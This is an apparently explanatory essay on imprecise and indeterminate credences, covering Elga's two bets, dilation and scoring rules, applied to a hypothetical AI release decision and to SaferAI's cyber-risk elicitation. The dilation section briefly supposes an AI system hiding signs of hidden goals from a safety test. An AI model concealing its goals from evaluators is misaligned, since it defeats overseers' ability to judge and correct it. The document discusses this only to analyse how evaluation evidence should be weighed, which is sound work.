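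Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written about decisions under deep uncertainty, accepts that the ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary, but argues that a range with fuzzy ends is still less arbitrary than a single number. The release decision gives this some support. Under E-admissibility, release and withholding are both permissible whether the range is 1–10%, 2–9% or 1–15%, whereas moving a single credence from 4.5% to 5.5% reverses the decision. The arbitrary choice of endpoints matters more when an endpoint is close to 5%, or when the developer uses the worst-case rule.

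DiGiovanni's own argument rests on the premise that "we shouldn't arbitrarily narrow down our beliefs", as he puts it in *Permissive epistemology doesn’t imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness*. But he argues that even readers who don't mind arbitrariness, and think that people may believe more or less anything coherent, don't have to have single credences. If almost every coherent state of belief is allowed, excluding the indeterminate ones requires a further argument. DiGiovanni holds that the usual coherence conditions exclude them only if they assume from the start that a person can rank every pair of options. According to Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, the standard theories that judge credences by their accuracy are also permissive, since they allow people to switch between single credences and ranges without any new evidence.

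### A forecast with eight digits

Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* gives a shorter argument for indeterminacy. A friend, asked how likely it is to rain tomorrow, thinks for a moment and says "0.50496847". Most people would find this answer silly, and Clifton concludes that they already reject exact credences, at least for many real-world claims. If so, we can set aside arguments that ranges are irrational in principle, and the only remaining question is how wide a range should be in a given case.

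One reader gave the familiar reply that exact credences are an ideal to approximate, like considering every hypothesis and updating on all our evidence at once. Another pointed out that 0.5 is as exact as 0.50496847, since both are single numbers. This reader thought stating the longer number sounds silly because it implies that the extra digits matter to some decision and that further evidence would hardly change the forecast.

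The probability of rolling at least one six in ten throws of a fair die is 0.83849442, and a friend with a calculator could say so without sounding odd. So people object to digits that nothing could have produced, not to long decimals as such. In the rain forecast, the evidence doesn't seem to support the last few digits, and no human could detect them by introspection. A strict Bayesian can explain why the friend sounds silly by the limits of introspection alone.

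To separate the two, suppose the friend could read their own mind perfectly and found 0.50496847 there. Asking "why not 0.50496848?" would still make sense, and the friend would still have no answer. This is a better argument for indeterminacy than the original example, but it is much closer to the argument from unspecific evidence and no longer seems obvious. Someone persuaded by Carr could say that the friend has that credence, doubts that it is exactly the right one, and isn't irrational in either respect. The first reader made a similar concession, calling it a reasonable criticism that no evidence could ever lead a rational agent to an exact probability, while probably disagreeing with it.

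Even if the example works, it supports only very narrow ranges. Clifton suggests that a forecast of rain shouldn't be more exact than about one part in a thousand. If the developer's credence were indeterminate to that degree, it might run from 2.95% to 3.05%, and release would be the best option at every value in that range. A range as wide as 1–10% would have to be justified by a lack of evidence about the particular system.

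### Acting on a best guess

Many people who reject these arguments do so because they see no alternative to making a best guess and acting on it. Several argued this in a 2026 online debate about "cluelessness", the view that we can't tell whether our actions do more good than harm once we count all their long-run effects.

One critic argued that every credence comes down to how somebody's neurons happened to fire. This is true of all our beliefs, so if it were a reason to give up exact credences, it would also be a reason to give up every other belief, including the premises of the argument. DiGiovanni replied that credences usually aren't basic in this way. We form them from other beliefs, so it is fair to ask what supports them.

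The same critic thought a credence should be as exact as the decision requires. Nobody is likely to need a forecast of rain to eight decimal places, but the critic saw nothing wrong with giving one if a choice ever depended on the last digit. DiGiovanni answered that needing a number isn't evidence for any particular number. In the release decision, the developer has good reason to want to know whether the risk is above or below the break-even point of 5%, but that is no reason to think the risk is 3%.

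Another critic focused more on results. This critic thought a single credence was the right ideal, but treated how best to make decisions in practice as a separate and messy question. The critic expected best guesses to do better than ranges, provided people allow for errors in their models and take extra care when the downside is large. People who act only when an action looks good across the whole range would, in this critic's view, miss too many opportunities. The critic also suspected that any honest range would run from nearly 0 to nearly 100%, which would paralyse anyone who used it.

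The complaint about missed opportunities applies to Bewley's rule, which DiGiovanni doesn't recommend. On his view, if neither of two options is better under every function in the set, both are permissible, and doing nothing has no special status. He also denies that ranges have to be so wide, especially for decisions about the near future and the people around us.

Another problem with saying that best guesses lead to higher expected value is that expected value depends on the probability function used to calculate it. If we use the developer's best guess of 3%, releasing the system is 4 units better than withholding it, but if we use a credence of 8%, it is 6 units worse. To say that the developer does better by releasing, we have to favour the first calculation, and someone with an indeterminate credence sees no reason to do that.

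A track record would avoid this circularity. Critics say that estimating expected values with single probabilities has worked well for short-term decisions, and that long-term decisions are no different in principle. DiGiovanni thinks that short-term decisions rarely test the use of single probabilities. If the evidence leaves open every risk from 2% to 4%, a best guess of 3% leads to the same release decision as every other figure in the range, so its success gives us no evidence about whether the developer should have had a single credence.

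Insurers and professional gamblers regularly make short-term decisions in which a slightly different probability would change their choice, and they can see over hundreds of cases whether their guesses make money. That gives them a decent reason to keep using best guesses, whatever they think about the philosophy. An AI developer deciding on a single release would learn very little from a good result, because a release without a disaster has a probability of 99% if the risk is 1%, and 90% if the risk is 10%.

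## Objections to indeterminate credences: forgone gains, dilation and scoring

Critics argue that someone who has no single credence in a claim can pass up free money when making choices that depend on it, become less certain whatever new evidence they learn, and give forecasts that no ordinary scoring method can score fairly.

### Two bets on rain

Elga imagines someone who is offered two bets on tomorrow's weather, one straight after the other. They know in advance that both offers are coming and that their opinion about rain won't change in between. They care only about money, and each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. If *p* is the probability of rain, the bets look like this:

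| Choice | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value in dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet against rain only | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25*p* |
| Bet on rain only | $15 | −$10 | 25*p* − 10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | 0 |

Elga holds that no rational person would refuse both bets, because taking both gains $5 whatever the weather. A rational person may still take just one. Someone who is 90% confident of rain expects to make $12.50 by taking only the bet on rain, which is more than the $5 from taking both.

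A person with a single credence *p* in rain will never refuse both bets. The bet against rain is worth taking if *p* is below 60%, and the bet on rain if *p* is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking.

Now suppose every probability of rain from 10% to 80% is permissible. The expected value of the bet against rain then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the bet on rain from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility and maximality allow the person to refuse the first offer and then the second. Levi accepted this result for his own pair of $55 and $45 gambles, where the person didn't know that a second offer was coming. Elga's person does know, which makes giving up the $5 harder to excuse.

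The developer who puts the risk of disaster between 1% and 10% could miss out on a certain profit in the same way. Suppose one company offers to pay the developer $6 for $100 of insurance against the disaster, and another offers to sell the developer the same insurance for $4. Accepting both would earn the developer $2 whether or not the disaster happens. But selling the insurance loses money on average if the risk is above 6%, and buying it loses money on average if the risk is below 4%, so the developer may reject one offer and then the other.

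### Rules that forbid refusing both

Elga looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still leaves people with indeterminate credences some freedom. He considers several and rejects them all.

The simplest option is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%. This rules out refusing both bets, but it also means that a ticket paying $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to the person. It is hard to see how evidence too unspecific to support a credence of exactly 45% could support a price of exactly $45.

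Another proposal is that a person's choices narrow their range. When the person refuses the bet against rain, their range shrinks from 10–80% to 60–80%, and they then have to accept the bet on rain. But they have learned nothing about the weather. Elga gives the example of someone who could reasonably put on either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. On this proposal, they should become confident that it will rain if they put on the poncho and that it won't if they put on the jacket.

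The person might instead keep their opinion about rain but, when they refuse the bet against rain, plan to accept the bet on rain, and then do so. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. He compares a case where she is offered the bet on rain after refusing the bet against rain with one where she was never offered the bet against rain. The bet on rain would have the same consequences for her in both cases, and her opinion about rain is the same, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to take it in one case but not the other. A bare rule against breaking plans seems to him no better than a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

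He makes the same objection to a rule under which each refusal is permissible separately but the sequence of two refusals is irrational. Under this rule too, Sally's refusal of the bet on rain would be open to criticism in only one of the two cases.

The objection to planning is less decisive than the others. Some decision theorists think a rational person should sometimes stick to a plan even when it doesn't serve their desires at that moment, because people who stick to plans do better overall. If Sally sticks to a plan, for example, she is sure not to end up with nothing when she could have had $5. Elga acknowledges this view but doesn't find it convincing.

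### The worst-case rule takes both bets

Elga originally thought that the worst-case rule could also permit refusing both bets. Several critics pointed out that this was a mistake, and Elga (2012) agreed in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

The worst-case rule requires a different choice when the person looks ahead. If they have already taken the bet against rain, adding the bet on rain guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves them with a lowest expected value of −$5, so they will add it. If they have refused the bet against rain, the bet on rain has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, so they will refuse that too. They can therefore foresee at the start that taking the first bet leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, and the rule requires them to take both bets.

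This also avoids the objection about Sally. She refuses the bet on rain whether she refused the earlier bet or was never offered it. She accepts only when she already has the opposite bet, and then her total winnings are different.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that the worst-case rule never permits refusing both bets if the person knows their own credal set and is certain that they will choose rationally later, remember their first choice and not change their mind about rain. These conditions are reasonable for an ideally rational person who knows all the offers in advance. Elga gave no reason to prefer his stronger demand, which omits these conditions.

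Chandler also shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance violate even the weaker version. Suppose the credal set contains only two functions, one that gives rain a probability of 1 and one that gives it a probability of 0, and the person thinks there is a 50% chance that they will take the second bet whether or not they take the first. If rain has a probability of 1, refusing the first bet has an expected value of $7.50 and taking it has an expected value of −$2.50, so E-admissibility permits refusing. When the second bet is offered, E-admissibility permits refusing that too, because refusing has the higher expected value if rain has a probability of 0.

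So Elga's argument challenges the more permissive rules but doesn't refute indeterminate credences in general. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers another rule that gives Elga's verdict on the two bets, then describes a more complicated series of choices that defenders of indeterminate credences will find harder to handle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley has argued that this rule and two similar proposals have problems with a version of Ellsberg's bets.

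### Is it irrational to refuse both?

The other way to answer Elga is to deny that refusing both bets is always irrational. Elga admits he has no further argument for this premise and asks readers to imagine the case vividly and agree.

Taking both bets is better than taking neither, whatever the weather, but Chandler points out that the person never faces a choice between both and neither. They first decide whether to take one bet and later whether to take the other. If they could choose a complete plan at the start, every rule for indeterminate credences discussed above would exclude refusing both, because under every function in the set that plan is worth $0 and taking both is worth $5.

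Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that a rule may permit refusing both bets. In their view, a person should make the best decision they can at the time, even if their choices, looked at afterwards, add up to something worse than another series of choices would have. Once the person has refused the bet against rain, the sure $5 is no longer available, so it gives them no reason to accept the bet on rain.

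This is a good defence of the second refusal, but the person could have foreseen the loss of the $5 when they made the first. How bad that looks depends on what they expected to do next. If they were sure they would take the bet on rain after taking the bet against it, and refuse it otherwise, then their first choice was between $5 and nothing, and even E-admissibility would have required them to take the first bet. The permissive rules allow two refusals only when the person expects to act differently or doesn't know what they will do. Someone who saw both offers coming could have decided how to respond by considering them together.

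Bradley and Steele also argue that Elga's reasoning would prove too much, because it could equally show that every two goods can be compared. Consider someone who can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome. They might reasonably swap the Paris job for the Rome one, and later swap back to the Paris job at a slightly lower salary. They end up with a worse job than they started with, but few people would conclude that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of jobs.

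The bets do show that people with indeterminate credences can miss out on a gain when they make decisions one at a time. But Schervish and colleagues showed that the main rules don't lead people into a series of bets that they are sure to lose, and people can usually avoid missing the gain by considering related decisions together. The missed gain also has no bearing on whether the evidence about rain supports one number, so someone whose evidence supports a range can't justify a single credence just by noticing that it would be profitable to have one.

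### Dilation

The philosopher Roger White (2010) raised a different problem, which statisticians call dilation. In such cases, learning the answer to a question widens a person's range of probabilities, whichever answer it is.

Suppose that every probability from 10% to 90% is permissible for a claim *X*, such as a statement about the history of a country you know nothing about. A friend who knows whether *X* is true takes a fair coin and writes the true statement, *X* or not-*X*, on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She then paints over the markings that show which side is heads. She tosses the coin in front of you, and it lands with *X* on top. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

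Before you looked, the probability of heads was 50%, because the coin is fair. But *X* is on top if the coin landed heads and *X* is true, or if it landed tails and *X* is false. So the probability of heads is now the same as the probability of *X* if *X* is on top, or of not-*X* if not-*X* is on top.

| Probability of *X* | Heads, before looking | Heads, if *X* is on top | Heads, if not-*X* is on top |
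| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Every function in the set starts at 50% for heads. After you look, the range is 10–90% whichever statement you see.

White found this hard to accept because you know nothing about *X*, so seeing it on top doesn't seem to give you any evidence about how the coin landed. He also argued that dilation violates the Reflection principle, which requires your credence now to match what you expect it to be later. You know before looking that your range for heads will soon be 10–90%, so Reflection seems to require that range already, although you know that the coin is fair.

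Defenders reply that the statement on top *is* relevant to heads under every credence function except the one that gives *X* exactly 50%. Someone who is 90% sure of *X* should take seeing *X* on top as good evidence of heads. If ten people with different credences in *X* watched the toss, they would all start at 50% for heads and then disagree, without any of them having made a mistake. A person who regards all ten views as permissible is in much the same position as the group.

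The reply to the Reflection argument is that the two ranges of 10–90% are the same only as intervals, and the interval, as with the urn, leaves out how the claims are related. The function that rises to 90% when *X* is on top falls to 10% when not-*X* is. Its average over the two results is 50%, as Reflection requires, and the same is true of every other function in the set.

These replies show that dilation follows from treating each function consistently, though the result still seems odd. The example itself may be partly responsible. Hart and Titelbaum (2015) suggest that people have poor intuitions about learning that two claims are either both true or both false, even when they have single credences. You learn this about heads and *X* when *X* lands on top. The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubt that this will explain away every case.

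As with the two conflicting witnesses, the person's range is wider after the toss even though they have more evidence than before.

### Paying to avoid a free test

Dilation can affect the release decision if nobody knows how to interpret a test. Suppose every function in the developer's credal set puts the system's risk of disaster at 4%. A new test for hidden goals can find few signs of them or many. Finding few is reassuring on one view but a warning on another, because a dangerous system would hide the signs.

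Let the first view say that a system bound for disaster shows few signs 20% of the time and any other system does so 80% of the time. The second view reverses these figures. The risk after the test is then:

| View of the test | Risk before | Risk if it finds few signs | Risk if it finds many signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few signs are reassuring | 4% | 1% | 14% |
| Few signs are a warning | 4% | 14% | 1% |

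If both views are permissible, the range goes from exactly 4% to 1–14% whatever the test finds.

Without the test, release has an expected utility of 2 and is the best option. After the test, the worst-case rule uses the 14% figure and requires the developer to withhold, for a utility of 0. A developer who follows this rule can foresee that running the test will lower their expected utility by 2 units, so they should refuse to run it even if it is free, and would give up as much as 2 units to avoid it.

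This is strange because running the test is better on either view of it. Someone who held just one of the views would release after the reassuring result and withhold after the other, and would expect about 6.2 units from doing so, compared with 2 from releasing without a test. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person with a single credence should never expect free information to make their decisions worse.

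People who follow the worst-case rule avoid losing $5 on Elga's bets, but the rule can require them to pay to stay ignorant. Elga made this point in his errata, and Bradley and Steele also object that the rule has counterintuitive consequences in other cases.

A developer who uses E-admissibility is in a better position. Both releasing and withholding are permissible after the test, so they can decide in advance to release regardless of the result. The test then neither harms nor benefits them. But if they expect to abandon that plan and withhold, they too should want to avoid the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Bradley and Steele (2016) found a sense in which Good's result partly survives for credal sets.

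The most useful response to such a test would be to find out what its results mean. If the developer could try the test on systems whose goals are already known, the results might soon rule out one of the two views, and the range would narrow again.

### Ranges that never narrow

No number of passed safety tests will narrow the full range from 0 to 100%. Each pass on the test that is right 80% of the time divides the odds of disaster by four, but for any number of passes, some probability functions started close enough to 100% to remain near it. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

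A slightly narrower range doesn't have the problem. The table assumes that the results of different tests are independent once we know whether the system is bound for disaster.

| Highest risk at the start | After 3 passes | After 6 passes | After 9 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 61% | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| 99.99% | 99.4% | 71% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer whose range goes up to 99% can release the system after six passes, because every permissible risk is then below the break-even point of 5%. A developer whose range goes up to 99.99% needs nine passes.

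Walley wasn't worried by the last row. He considered the full range a model of complete ignorance, too trivial to be much use in practice, and noted that ranges close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief.

Either answer lets people learn but makes the ends of the range matter. The number of tests the developer needs depends on whether the range stops at 99% or 99.99%, and someone who is completely ignorant has no reason to choose one over the other. The worry about arbitrary endpoints is therefore more serious for very wide ranges than for a range such as 1–10%, where a little evidence has already ruled out the extremes.

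Another approach is to discard functions that predicted the evidence very badly. A function that started with a probability of disaster near 100% assigned a probability of about 0.006% to six passes in a row, while one that started at 1% assigned them about 26%. Discarding functions like the first would let the range narrow. But someone would have to decide how bad a prediction must be to rule a function out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that nobody has yet worked out the details.

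### Scoring a single credence

Forecasts that give a single credence are simple to score. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast of disaster scores 0.01 if there is no disaster and 0.81 if there is one.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their real credence. For someone with a credence *p* who reports *q*, the expected score is:

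*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. An evaluator with a credence of 3% expects a score of 0.0291 for reporting 3%, 0.0295 for reporting 1%, and 0.0340 for reporting 10%.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If we used the plain difference instead of its square, the same evaluator would expect a penalty of 0.058 for reporting 3% but only 0.030 for reporting 0%, so they would do best to report no risk.

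De Finetti also used scores like this to argue that credences should obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain has a total Brier score of 0.52 whatever happens, which is worse than the 0.50 they would get by giving 50% to each. Joyce turned this into an argument about accuracy alone, without money or prizes. If a score measures how far a person's credences are from the truth, nobody should want to hold credences if some alternative would be closer to the truth whatever happens.

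### Scoring a range

A forecaster may honestly put the chance of rain between 50% and 70%, but as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out, the classical proper scoring rules can't take account of that kind of uncertainty. It is easy to invent rules that score a range. These are three ways of doing it for the range 1–10%:

| Method | Score if no disaster | Score if disaster |
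| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the scores of the two ends | 0.0051 | 0.8951 |
| Use the end closer to the truth | 0.0001 | 0.8100 |
| Score the midpoint, 5.5% | 0.0030 | 0.8930 |

If we score a range by averaging the scores of its two ends, an evaluator would do better to report 5.5% than 1–10%, whether or not there is a disaster. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* shows that scoring only the end closer to the truth instead favours the widest possible range, because one end of 0–100% always matches the outcome and gets a perfect score. Scoring the midpoint gives 1–10%, 5–6% and 5.5% the same score, so it provides no reason to report one rather than another.

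A theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2012) shows that a cleverer formula won't solve this. They proved that no continuous scoring rule that gives real numbers can be strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, set out a slightly more general version, in which the following conditions can't all hold if a range can be a rational state of belief:

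- The score depends only on the person's state of belief and on whether the claim is true.
- Similar states of belief get similar scores.
- Each score is a single real number.
- If one state is at least as accurate as another whatever the truth, anyone who counts the less accurate state as rational must count the other as rational too.
- A rational person counts only their own state as rational, as far as accuracy is concerned.

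Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler call the last condition strict immodesty. The Brier score has this property for single credences, since expected scores calculated with a given credence are better for that credence than for any other.

### Can accuracy ever favour a range?

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, gives an argument that helps to explain why numerical scores fail here. As a single credence in a claim rises from 0 to 1, its Brier score if the claim is true falls smoothly from 1 to 0. Whatever score a range gets if the claim is true, some single credence therefore gets exactly the same one. Now compare the two if the claim is false:

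- If the range has the better score, the single credence is never more accurate than the range and is sometimes less accurate.
- If the single credence has the better score, the same is true of the range.

Schoenfield assumes that no state of belief that obeys the rules of probability can be beaten in this way, because defenders of ranges think each such state is sometimes the right response to the evidence. If so, the two scores must be equal, and every range has a single credence that is exactly as accurate whatever the truth.

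Her main example is a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 5% and 95%. Joyce thinks a person with only this evidence ought to have a credence that covers the whole range. But if a single credence is always equally accurate, a concern for accuracy can't explain why anyone *ought* to have the range instead. This is awkward for Joyce, who also holds that rules of evidence exist to help people reach accurate beliefs.

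One reply is that the accuracy of a range shouldn't be a single number. Schoenfield argues that this doesn't help with the coin. The range of 5–95% is symmetrical, so it should be equally accurate whether the coin lands heads or tails, however we measure accuracy. The same is true of a credence of 50%. So if the range were more accurate than a credence of 50% when the coin lands heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin lands tails, and her assumption rules out its being more accurate in both cases.

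Accuracy also gives no reason to prefer 50% to the range, since 50% is never more accurate. Almost everyone accepts that people should have a credence of 50% that a coin they know is fair will land heads, but a concern for accuracy can't explain why. Schoenfield concludes that people who want accuracy to explain all the rules of rational belief should deny that ranges are even permissible. A defender of ranges could instead conclude that accuracy doesn't explain all of these rules, and that a credence should also reflect how specific the evidence is. Schoenfield allows for this view, and her result doesn't undermine the argument from unspecific evidence for anyone who holds it.

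People who want to keep both accuracy and ranges have tried giving up different conditions. Joyce gives up the requirement that scores be real numbers. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give up strict immodesty, which requires people to count their own state as rational and every other state as irrational. They consider two people who are 90% and 90.1% confident of rain and ask whether each should think the other irrational. If people need only count their own state as rational, numerical scores for ranges are possible. But such a score doesn't give an evaluator a strict reason to report their real range, and someone checking forecasts would want it to.

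*Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* instead measures how close a credence is to the objective chance of the event. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be 20%, 50% or 80%. Only a set that includes all three is sure to contain the correct chance. The proposal first excludes sets that could miss the chance, then those that are wider than necessary. This leaves a range from 20% to 80%, which is the result defenders of ranges wanted.

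The order of the two steps matters, because if we started by penalising width, a single credence of 50% would come out best. The paper claims only that a concern for accuracy could support ranges if we measure accuracy this way, not that ranges are ever required. The method would also be hard to use for AI risk, since we can observe whether a disaster happens but not what its chance was.

### Checking an evaluator's record

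When an evaluator's range is an imprecise credence, there is no single number to score. It makes sense to ask for a best guess along with the range and apply the Brier score to the guess. Otherwise, whoever checks the record has to supply a number. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, address the related problem that most research on forecasting covers only clearly defined events with numerical probabilities. Inferring a number makes a vague forecast easier to score, but the result may depend partly on how well the reader has understood the forecaster.

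If the range is an indeterminate credence, scoring a best guess would test a number the evaluator doesn't have. We can still check their ranges against what happens over many forecasts. Suppose an evaluator gives a range of 1–10% to each of 200 claims about AI systems, such as whether users will get past a particular safeguard within a year. If the ranges are good, we should expect roughly 2 to 20 claims to come true. If 40 do, the ranges were probably too low.

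An evaluator could pass this check by giving every claim a range of 0–100%, so the width of the ranges matters too. Combining the two results into one score would require deciding how much extra width is acceptable for fewer misses, and the theorem implies that no continuous numerical score could do this while always making the honest range the uniquely best report. Publishing the two results separately is probably better, because a regulator who rewards evaluators on a single score may change the ranges they report. For example, averaging the scores of the two ends would push evaluators towards single numbers they don't believe, and using only the end closer to the outcome would push them towards ranges too wide to help anyone decide.

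## What numerical ranges in AI risk estimates represent

Most methods evaluators use to produce ranges for AI risk would give a range even if everyone involved had a single exact credence. A range can come from one expert's doubts about how often attackers succeed, disagreement within a panel, a comparison of two possible futures, or a short list of test results. We have to look at how a range was produced to find out whether it expresses an imprecise credence, an indeterminate one, or neither.

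### How SaferAI asks experts for an interval

SaferAI, an organisation that builds quantitative models of AI risk, published two papers on its approach in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The method divides each attack into factors that experts can estimate, such as the number of attackers, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The experts' estimates are conditional on what AI can do. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain type of malware if it has access to an AI model and a certain coding task is the hardest one that the model can reliably solve.

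The experts answer in four stages, using a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate):

1. Each expert studies the risk model and the background data alone, then gives a first set of estimates with written reasons.
2. The experts discuss the results as a group and concentrate on the biggest disagreements, while experienced forecasters probe their reasoning.
3. Each expert gives a second set of estimates. They don't have to agree with each other, or to change their first answers.
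4. The researchers combine the second set.

For every estimate, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. The confidence has to be a single number from 50% to 100%.

### What one expert's interval means

SaferAI intends the interval to represent the expert's uncertainty about an average, such as the average success rate of a certain kind of attacker at a certain step, rather than the variation from one attack to the next. Like the engineer who was unsure of a component's failure rate, the expert can therefore give a wide interval while having a single credence and knowing exactly what it is.

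SaferAI fits a curve to the expert's answers. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Suppose an expert's best guess for a success rate is 20%, and they are 90% confident that the rate is between 6% and 58%. A beta distribution with its peak at 20% fits these answers closely and has a mean of 29%. If the curve accurately represents the expert's beliefs, their credence that a given attempt will succeed is 29%. This is well above their best guess because the interval extends much further above 20% than below it.

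The calculation treats the best guess as the most likely value. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that experts tend to report the most likely value when asked for a central estimate. If an expert instead meant 20% as an average, their credence would be 20%, and the curve would overstate it.

An expert with an indeterminate credence could give the same interval. They might think that the evidence rules out rates below 6% and above 58% but favours no rate in between. This expert could answer the questions about the extremes, but would have no belief to report for the other two, since they have no best guess and no single level of confidence. If they answered anyway, SaferAI would fit the same curve to their answers and get the same 29%.

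The method paper considers tools that could represent an expert's interval-valued beliefs, including networks built from credal sets. It accepts that they do this cleanly but does not use them, partly because they can be hard to compute with. The published intervals therefore support the interpretation that each expert has a single probability function only because the method assumes it.

One of SaferAI's checks suggests that experts may find it difficult to settle on precise probabilities. The team asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after replacing three of them with false figures and false reasons. They warned him that some values might be false but didn't say which. One of the three was the chance that a ransomware group manages to run its own code on a small company's computers. The team's real estimate was 50% (interval 20% to 90%), and the false one was 85%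 (interval 60% to 95%). The expert called the false figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60% (interval 40% to 80%).

His comments on all three false figures pointed towards the real ones, which SaferAI takes as a sign that expert review works. But he called one figure only "a little high" when it was 35 percentage points above the team's own. Like the people whose answers about the census depended on which number they saw first, he might also have suggested less than 60% if he hadn't just read 85%. His responses seem to fit an imprecise credence better than an exact one, though an indeterminate credence would also explain them.

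### Combining several experts

To combine the estimates, SaferAI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with random inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and calculates the resulting annual loss. The results of all the runs form the final range.

Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps each expert's opinions together. As with the two valves whose failure rates came from the same data, drawing each value separately would often pair one expert's high estimate with another's low one, and so understate the chance that every step succeeds.

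The final range mixes each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement between experts, so it doesn't describe any one expert's beliefs. Since the computer picks every expert equally often, the simulation amounts to a single probability function that gives each expert equal weight. An evaluator who adopted it would have a single credence in each outcome. An evaluator who saw no reason to weight the experts equally could treat other weights as permissible too. Their credence would then be indeterminate, but the simulation's range wouldn't show how wide that credence was.

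Treating such a range as a credal set can be a serious mistake. Murray and colleagues show the middle 50% of simulated losses around each estimate. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the human experts' distribution was so lopsided that its mean was above this whole interval. This can happen if, for example, nine runs in ten give a loss of $1 million and the tenth gives $100 million. The middle 50% of runs are then all at $1 million, but the mean is $10.9 million. Someone who applied a decision rule to the interval alone would leave out the mean, which matters most for expected utility.

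The width of an interval also affects the mean. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is the sum of the lowest value, four times the most likely value, and the highest value, divided by six. If the values run from 10 to 90 attackers and 20 is the most likely, the mean is 30. If they run only from 10 to 30, the mean drops to 20, although the most likely value hasn't changed.

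The human experts covered only one of the nine attack scenarios, so the team also used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the published risk estimate was lower with the AI systems of the time than without AI. The reason given in the simulated responses was that the AI tools might hinder such capable attackers, but the team also found that the simulated intervals were often much narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline estimates, which pulled the mean down.

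These intervals may not express anybody's credence. They depend partly on how the team described the five simulated experts and on a setting that makes the model's answers more varied. The simulated experts disagreed less than the human experts did, which could reflect real agreement or just a lack of variety among five versions of one model. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

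### Whether the widths matched the errors

If experts know how reliable their estimates are, their intervals should be wider where their best guesses are further from the truth. Nobody knows the true values, so SaferAI instead compared the width of each interval with the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average.

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each expert, the team calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the intervals get steadily wider as the best guesses get further from the group's average, and about 0 if there is no such pattern. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Murray and colleagues conclude that some experts adjusted their intervals appropriately, while others may have been consistently overconfident or underconfident.

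These figures are weak evidence of accuracy because, according to the study, all the experts might be far from the true value.

 

A low correlation isn't always a fault. An expert who knows something the others don't could reasonably disagree with them and still give a narrow interval. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence either, because the correlation depends only on how the widths are ranked. If an expert halved the width of every interval, the correlation would stay the same, but more of the intervals would miss the truth.

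Real outcomes would provide a better test. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before researchers run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. If experts gave 90% intervals for 50 such results, about 45 of the results should fall inside them.

A few answers in the study look like mistakes. AI assistance should generally help attackers, but one expert's value for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. A follow-up question might well have changed these answers, so they are better examples of people falling short of their own standards than of evidence that supports no single number.

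### Spread across a panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) about the future of AI. Its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked for the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

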